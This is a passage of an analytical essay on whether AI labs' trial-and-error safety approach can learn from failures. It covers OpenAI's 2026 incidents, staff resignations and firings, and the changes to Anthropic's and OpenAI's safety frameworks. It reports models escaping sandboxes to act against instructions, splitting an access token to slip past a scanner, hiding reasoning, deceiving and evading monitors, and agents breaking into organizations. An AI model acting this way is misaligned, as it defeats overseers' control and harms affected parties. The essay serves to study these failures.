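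The company's leaders kept to this view after the Hugging Face attack. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Sam Altman told a New York Times conference in November that the incident was a complete mistake, but that iterative deployment was the only known way to make the technology safe. Greg Brockman recalled a debate before OpenAI first let outside programmers build on its models. The alternative was to develop systems without contact with the real world until they were finished, which he found far more frightening. He did not want to be the person who switched on such a system.

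The most detailed support comes from the internal model that OpenAI took offline in 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Staff told the model to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, a scanner blocked the model because its command contained an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

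OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged the missed cases minor. Few testers would have thought of the split token in advance, so the episode is good evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss. But only OpenAI's own staff used the model, under monitoring, and the company could withdraw it at any time, so the episode supports cautious trials more than public release.

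OpenAI also attached conditions to its argument in 2025. It wrote that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. In that case, it said, the company might limit access to trusted users, or release only the tools an AI had developed and not the AI itself.

### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 statement but objected to its account of GPT-2's release. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before becoming incoherent, because it feared malicious use. Many academics thought the caution excessive or suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, some months after that, the whole model. In 2025 the company attributed its caution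 to its earlier belief in a sudden leap.

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. Brundage said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment, because it released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

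OpenAI's statement describes something very like double-loop learning. It says the company gave up a standing assumption about how AI progresses (part of *m*) and changed its attitude to release as a result. If Brundage is right, that assumption was not behind OpenAI's caution, and something else changed. He thought it was the burden of proof. He read the statement as implying that concerns are alarmist and that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". That would be a change in *e*, the rule for what counts as an error, and OpenAI had not announced one.

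The staged release of GPT-2 fits both accounts, since a company might hold a model back for either reason. Minutes or emails from 2019 could settle the dispute. Without them, the recollection of someone who was there is better evidence than a summary the company wrote six years later, when it had a policy to defend.

Brundage made this criticism in March 2025. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run of June 27 did not need to stop, which is how people behave when they expect proof of a concern before acting on it. His comment is therefore one of the few records of the old premise written before the failure by someone with inside knowledge. However, he was writing about public releases, and the June decision concerned an internal test.

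Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's next systems would differ only slightly from its previous ones. Nolan also noted that the statement did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group uses a model first and the company evaluates the results before widening access.

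### Robinson's objection

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay's main charge, that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable.

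In a radio interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the method "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" but was no longer good enough once OpenAI had agents that take actions in the world. This is the pattern James March called a competence trap.

OpenAI could accept that periodic failures are certain, because failures are where the method gets its lessons. What matters is how many of them nobody can undo. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure at each step, *s* the share of serious failures that are irreversible, and *n* the number of steps. If the steps are independent, then

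P(at least one irreversible failure) = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 10 percent and *n* is 20. The chance of at least one serious failure is then 88 percent. If one serious failure in 50 is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 4 percent. If one in five is irreversible, the chance is 33 percent. The company would see about the same number of failures in both cases until an irreversible one happened. Learning from failures should lower *p*, but *s* depends on what the models can do and what they can reach, and Robinson's complaint is mostly about *s*.

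He proposed two changes, which Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes. AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before they build significantly more capable ones. His examples for the first change were nuclear power plants and busy airports, and Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him on their "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He told the radio interviewer that an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but other safeguards keep the mistake from causing a disaster.

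In 2025 OpenAI had already written that it drew on the layered defenses of aerospace and nuclear power, so that every layer would have to fail before an incident could happen. But Robinson had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns, according to a long Chinese version of his essay in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. If that was true of the whole staff, OpenAI's layered defense was an espoused theory that nobody there had practiced in the industries it came from. Robinson can speak only for the people he met, however, and OpenAI could easily answer him by naming other staff who have that experience.

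Redundancy also protects less when barriers share a weakness. This matters more for AI than for aircraft because OpenAI's agents searched for shared weaknesses, which aircraft parts do not do. If three barriers each fail in one attempt out of ten, and fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If one attempt in 100 exploits a weakness that all three share, the combined rate rises to about 1.1 percent, 11 times as high. Robinson saw this difficulty. He said that if an AI became better at leaving a sandbox than people were at keeping it in, developers would have to rely on its wanting to do the right thing, so he asked for new science as well as more layers.

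Experience in a hazardous industry does not guarantee good judgment. NASA had plenty of experience when its managers accepted the foam losses. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear engineering learned through disasters that killed thousands of people. A defender of iterative deployment could call that the same method, but air accident investigators could nearly always find the wreckage, and the airline industry survived every crash.

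The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that OpenAI replied to Robinson by saying it was ensuring that its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that same week. This shows that OpenAI does sometimes stop, but it doesn't answer Robinson's main objection, because pausing after something has gone wrong is part of iterative deployment, and Robinson wanted enough protection in place beforehand.

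### Whether failures will stay visible and recoverable

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, that engineers can solve most problems by building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, but that this fails if nobody notices the problem or if the first failure leaves no chance to try again. He concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on these cases, since ordinary engineering would probably solve the rest.

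In the earlier notation, a hidden problem never shows up in *x* or never registers under *e*, as when the thermostat hangs above a radiator. After a final failure, the company has an observation but no later action to change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of AI more capable than people, discussed such a failure in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. OpenAI had given uncertainty as a reason to learn from experience. MIRI replied that uncertainty is a reason to wait if there is a decent chance of human extinction.

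The evidence on visibility is mixed. The model that split the token said openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Newer models may be less forthcoming. According to a November 2026 Axios report summarized in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced internal ones have given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Some failures are also discovered late for ordinary reasons. OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organizations, and that it was searching about 50 petabytes of data to find the full extent, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Developers can still learn from a failure found in old records, but not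 in time for the release that followed it.

The GitHub submission was a small but irreversible step. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other contestants had already seen the technique, and several later records built on it, including one by a rival company's model. No harm followed, because the technique was a clever way to train a small model. If the submission had contained a stolen password or instructions for a weapon, OpenAI would have been equally unable to recall that information.

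Altman and Robinson disagree less about principle than their public statements suggest. In a Politico interview reported by Dnews, Altman said the world would have to accept some bad things, such as scams, in exchange for AI's benefits. He did not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. Robinson told the radio interviewer that he thought loss of control was still some way off. His essay quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, on the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. So both think trial and error is unacceptable when an error could be irreversible, but they differ over how soon that could happen and whether OpenAI would recognize the danger in time.

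The Hugging Face attack is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The main model in it had never been released, so holding back releases would not have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. But Brockman's contrast between early release and development in isolation also leaves out the possibility that a model causes damage during testing.

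Investigators could use OpenAI's records to narrow the disagreement. For each serious failure, they would need to know whether staff or outsiders noticed it first, how long that took, and what could no longer be undone by then. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, but OpenAI's own monitor caught the September escape within 15 minutes. It would support OpenAI's premise if staff kept finding failures first as models improved, and Robinson's if outsiders increasingly did.

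### Why the premise is hard to revise from inside

Robinson attributes the failure to reconsider the method mostly to pace. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he described "perpetual sprints" from one launch to the next and wrote that staff were too busy to think about major changes. He felt that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in thinking, but that the speed made this next to impossible. The hospital nurses were in a similar position, because coping with each shift's failures took up the time they might have spent looking for causes.

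Even OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack took this form. It moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, in what it called its first "safety sprint". This sacrificed real product development and is probably a good way to close known holes, but people in the middle of a sprint are less likely to question whether the company should be doing one.

Rivalry differs from the barriers Argyris described in that nobody is embarrassed to mention it. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the risks were too great to keep up the current pace and called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk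 agreed. All three can believe that the industry is moving too fast and still keep up the pace, provided each also believes that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. No company can revise that belief by examining its own records, because it concerns what the others would do.

Past success also makes learning by release harder to question. Robinson wrote that the moment called for a "humility that isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". In 2025 OpenAI itself called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because whether people saw it as a setback or a learning opportunity for safety depended on what they already expected of AI progress. Someone who believed in iterative deployment could therefore take the launch as confirmation.

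AI developers have few staff from hazardous industries, so few of their employees take for granted that safety must be shown before release. An engineer from a nuclear plant would expect the operator to show that a reactor is safe before starting it, while an engineer from a software company would expect to fix what breaks. If everyone at a meeting comes from software, nobody needs to suppress the nuclear engineer's view, because it does not occur to them.

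Turnover removes some of the people who have the relevant insights. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised it. Gizmodo's timeline then lists the end of that team, Brundage's departure in October 2024, the end of a successor team in February 2026, and then the resignations of Josh Achiam, the successor team's former leader, and Johannes Heidecke, the safety chief. Argyris and Schön would not count an insight as the organization's if it left with the person who had it. Outsiders cannot tell how much these people wrote into procedures before leaving.

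OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. When Mrinank Sharma resigned as leader of a safeguards research team at Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. His remark is close to Argyris's distinction between espoused theory and theory-in-use, but he did not say which actions he meant.

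### Can employees challenge the premise?

Argyris predicted that a challenge to a governing premise would become undiscussable, but OpenAI's stated policy is to invite disagreement. It ended its 2025 statement by asking for feedback, especially from people who disagreed with it.

In its simple form, the prediction that staff will avoid the subject is wrong about AI companies. OpenAI employees emailed executives about unmonitored tests and got an answer. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to keep training new ones. But according to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), some of the sources said that top executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that leaders would put profit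 before safety. The staff may be discussing the premise mainly with one another. The surgical teams in the debriefing study had the same problem, because what they learned had no regular route to the executives who could act on it.

The dismissal of three researchers is harder to interpret. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which follows Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the chats were reportedly set to disappear. All three deny breaking any rules.

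The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that the way the company communicated their dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement.

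A company that punishes dissent might have fired them, but so might one that only enforces confidentiality, if it believed that staff had sent design secrets to an outsider in disappearing messages. The firing alone is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. It would help to know whether the company had also fired people who shared similar details for reasons unrelated to safety. Whatever the motive, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less to outside evaluators. Ordinary privacy would explain why OpenAI gave no more specific reason, but without one the remaining staff cannot work out which conversations are safe.

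The Wall Street Journal described the three people OpenAI fired as having pressed internally to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. The leak inquiry reportedly began after an article about Astra, which was said to use a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. Iterative deployment depends on seeing failures, so whatever the reason for the firings, OpenAI lost three people who had been defending the visibility its own method needs.

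### How much weight the testimony can bear

Insiders know things that outsiders can't learn from published documents, such as how much time a launch left for reconsidering decisions. Robinson worked on the reports for 12 launches, so he had an unusually good view of this. He probably knew less about which alternatives the executives had considered, or about research that never reached a launch. The Axios report's summaries don't make clear whether its two dozen sources represent a large share of the safety staff or a small minority of the workforce at companies that employ thousands.

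People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample. Employees satisfied with the company's caution rarely write essays about it, and those who stay have their own reasons to think well of the company, including pay and friendships. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* raises the suspicion that people who helped build these systems are complaining late, and answers that they also know the weak points best. It lists further departures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a grievance against one employer would not explain them all. But the departures are not independent. Robinson wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues", and people who have read each other's resignation letters may repeat each other's reasoning.

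Checkable claims deserve the most weight. Robinson wrote that the automatic shutdown had failed in September, and OpenAI's incident report confirms it. Brundage's claim about GPT-2 would be easy to check if OpenAI opened its files from 2019. Robinson's statement that the culture is broken is a judgment, so readers can assess it only by checking the factual claims around it.

Testimony from someone with the opposite interest is also valuable. While defending iterative deployment at the November conference, Brockman said that models had become capable enough that the company had to think about safety, security and alignment. He called this new and a big cultural change for the whole industry. Robinson had written a month earlier that the culture had not caught up with the systems.

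## Safety rules and training pauses as evidence of changed premises

Former employees' testimony depends on what they remember and why they left. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. It is a more reliable record of the developer's premises, because each version is dated and anyone can compare the versions. The most important clauses cover what makes the company stop, who decides, how much evidence is enough, and what happens if a rival carries on. But frameworks record only what a company espouses. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to stop some of its training and delay a major model is better evidence of its theory-in-use.

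### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they improved faster than Anthropic could apply the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic sorted those procedures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. By 2025, ASL-2 covered ordinary models and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

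Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made the promise more exact. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and the security was not ready, the policy said, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made these decisions and then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

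The promise was narrower than its reputation suggests. The same two people could approve interim measures that gave equivalent protection, and Anthropic expected that it would rarely need harsher steps, such as deleting a model. A footnote also allowed an exception if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

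Anthropic had also relaxed limits that it found hard to keep. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version set a six-month deadline. It had also promised a margin of safety between its models and each threshold, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. When it found that its tests could not confidently establish this margin, it replaced the number with a general requirement. The reasons were sensible. The short deadline, for example, had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Still, in both cases Anthropic changed the limit to match its existing practice.

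### The rewrite of February 2026

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the policy's most significant update yet. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

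Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, and its own precautions are weaker. If there were three such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70 percent chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have evidence about all three only 34 percent of the time. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and called this a clarification.

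Its main reason was the premise about rivals from the first section. If one developer pauses and the others press on, Anthropic argued, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. Whether that is right depends on two quantities. Let *r* be the risk that Anthropic's models add in a year, and *d* the extra risk from each of *k* rivals because Anthropic has dropped out. A lone pause makes the world safer only if

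*r* > *kd*

Suppose *r* is 2 percentage points and there are three rivals. A pause then does more harm than good if *d* exceeds two-thirds of a point. But if a pause encouraged rivals to slow down, *d* would be negative and the benefit of the pause would exceed *r*.

Anthropic (2026) did not estimate either quantity in its announcement of the new version. It did report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, so rivals do sometimes follow. However, publishing a framework is far easier than stopping work, and this doesn't show that they would copy a pause.

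The announcement also gives other reasons. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge without clearly being dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards at higher levels looked impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

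| Question | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | A model needs safeguards that are not ready | A very capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" it | A "High" rating blocks release, and a "Critical" rating also restricts development, until safeguards are sufficient |
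| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; the board and the trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major part of the case | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| How much evidence is enough? | Proof that the model is well below the threshold, or that the safeguards work | A "strong argument" about risk, in a published report | Reports showing that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
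| What if a rival proceeds? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, with conditions | Anthropic has no duty to delay | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

Anthropic thus loosened its promise to stop but took on stricter reporting duties. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some cases. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The July revision loosened one requirement, so Anthropic now has to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff with clearance.

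Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds. Its 2025 policy required extra precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new policy drops this threshold, covers the danger of sabotage by AI separately, and reserves its strongest measures on automated research for a much higher level.

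By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a threshold that would be crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of AI. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If a chip shortage would have cut the gain to threefold but AI tools kept it at ninefold, the tools would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been (3 × 3). Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed in that case, because the overall trend had not sped up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may be a reason to expect progress to continue at the same pace.

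### A premise revised without an incident

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally passes most of the six tests. Its old premise, that it should keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals do, is recorded and dated. In 2025, Anthropic had to pause if a model crossed a threshold and it lacked the safeguards, even if it knew little about other companies' precautions. Since February 2026, it may continue in that situation. The new rule applies to biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. Anthropic also does worse by the standard of its old goal, because it now accepts that its models may pose a high risk.

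Anthropic has also kept the new rule so far, through four more revisions of the policy by July. In August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 had tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable.

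The rewrite does not meet the condition that a failure prompted it. Anthropic described the danger that a careful developer would fall behind reckless ones, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". The person who led the work explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been pushing for the change for about a year. Argyris would still have recognized an error, because the thresholds turned out vaguer and governments slower than Anthropic had expected, but none of the reasons for the change involved an accident. An organization can therefore revise a governing premise without an incident, and the new premise can allow it to take more risk. Whether the world becomes riskier as a result depends on *r* and *d*.

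Critics and defenders disagree about how much changed. The new policy's lead author points out that Anthropic could always revise its promises and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar ones. The footnote in version 2.2 supports this. But the author also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies, and called the change "massive".

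The commenter is right that the default has changed. In 2025, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival was acting recklessly. Now it has a duty to stop only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. This shifts the burden of proof in the opposite direction from SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program.

The new policy also includes a roadmap of safety targets, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". At NASA and in the Navy, reviewers treated the slide from requirements to goals as a sign of decay. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and promised to grade its own progress in public, so outsiders can at least see what it gave up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting this was better than quietly breaking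 them just before a release.

### What OpenAI's rules required

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model rated High for a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the leadership receives these recommendations and decides.

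OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework was stricter than the 2023 original in some respects and looser in others. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the original had covered in a single sentence the critic found "extremely frustrating". But the critic thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. Under a provision much like Anthropic's footnote, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

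Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI also no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In 2023, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, it had reserved its highest rating in this category for a model that could persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests. Mowshowitz found the argument for removing the category unpersuasive.

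The following week OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The update was an early sign that a chatbot could influence a great many people in ways the company had not tested for. It does not prove that removing the old category was wrong, because the flattery was not the deliberate manipulation that category described.

### What stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI first applied its rule on Critical models in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI had also just dealt with the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path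 to Astra* (2026) describe what the company stopped and restarted.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it resumed or released |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some runs, one at a time, under new controls |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, under stricter controls |
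| August 7 | Astra's development slowed, and its release put back | – |
| August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold | – |
| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold | A large run for future versions of Astra |
| September 3 | Advanced hacking abilities limited to selected users | Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra |

Astra reached the public 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown and two days after the company gave it a definite Critical rating. That rating, the framework's highest, requires safeguards but does not rule out release, and OpenAI judged that it had met the requirement.

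The evidence the developer published for resuming was mostly about Astra's behavior. In tests modeled on the July attack, with the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited hacking requests that users had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior.

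These are large improvements, but a test modeled on the last failure is weak evidence about the next one, as Anthropic's blackmail tests showed. Even with zero failures in 100 such tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. The run that OpenAI restarted on August 28 was also for later versions of the model, whose behavior nobody could yet have tested. The quality of the containment therefore mattered more than the test results for that run, and the September escape came 23 days after the restart.

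OpenAI also accepted a decline in monitoring when it released Astra, rather than treating it as a reason to wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had named monitoring as one of the three safeguards on which its development of stronger models depended. The company promised to keep investigating and reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

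The monitoring itself is OpenAI's clearest continuing sacrifice. The company estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the total supply of computing power is fixed, those models can do only about 83 percent as much work with monitoring as without it (1 ÷ 1.2).

### Asking everyone to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that they asked the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown. They saw a real risk of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark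 Chen; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Shane Legg of Google DeepMind; and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

These people have considerable influence over how fast their companies move, so their signatures are stronger evidence than a petition by outsiders. But signing did not commit their companies to anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit for the letter to two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and mentions a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind it. Platformer reports that some investors called the talk of a slowdown an attempt by the leading companies to get regulators to protect them from competition.

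The letter is consistent with Anthropic's February rewrite. Both are based on the belief that one company's restraint achieves little while others carry on, and both are meant to change the circumstances that make this true, not to challenge the belief. The same applies to Amodei's September proposal for an industry-wide slowdown, which Altman and Musk supported. Their agreement would be much better evidence if they had named a measure of progress, a limit and a date, so that anyone could tell which company broke it first.

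The letter does suggest more urgency than Anthropic had shown in February, when the company wrote that effective government action on AI safety was achievable but was proving to be a long-term project in a political climate hostile to regulation. Five months later Amodei and a co-founder, Jack Clark, asked the government to begin planning a slowdown. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, went further in August and wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Most organizations find it easy to blame a rival's accident on carelessness, so a rule that Anthropic adopted because of OpenAI's failure would be unusually good evidence of double-loop learning.

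### A new premise about speed, or a delay for repairs?

What OpenAI wrote in August could support the view that it changed its premise about speed. It now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and it decided it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. After the September escape exposed gaps in the new controls, OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, and in October it scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

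The other view is that OpenAI stopped to fix what had broken and then carried on as planned. Altman's explanation of the slowdown gives this view some support. "We always said we would take action", he wrote, if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety. By his account, OpenAI had no old premise to give up. It observed something new about Astra (*x*) and followed an existing rule, which is single-loop learning at its best. The two-week pause also fits this view, because OpenAI paused while engineers strengthened the research systems and extended the monitoring.

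The six tests give a mixed result. The old premise is partly on record, because executives put the release schedule first when they replied to employees who had warned about unmonitored tests. The new rule contradicts that premise by making large runs at Astra's level wait until staff have evidence about both the run's containment and the model's behavior. The rule is a continuing burden and covers dangers other than hacking, though the strictest security applies to Astra and to hacking work. OpenAI stressed that its measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, so the failure was only one cause.

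The evidence on pressure is the most important and the hardest to interpret. A company that has only repaired a fault resumes as soon as the repair is done, whereas one that has changed its view of speed will sometimes wait even when nothing is broken. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run came close to that kind of waiting, because the company wanted more evidence of alignment as well as better containment. But the hold ended ten days after OpenAI announced that it was still in force, and Astra's release followed within a week.

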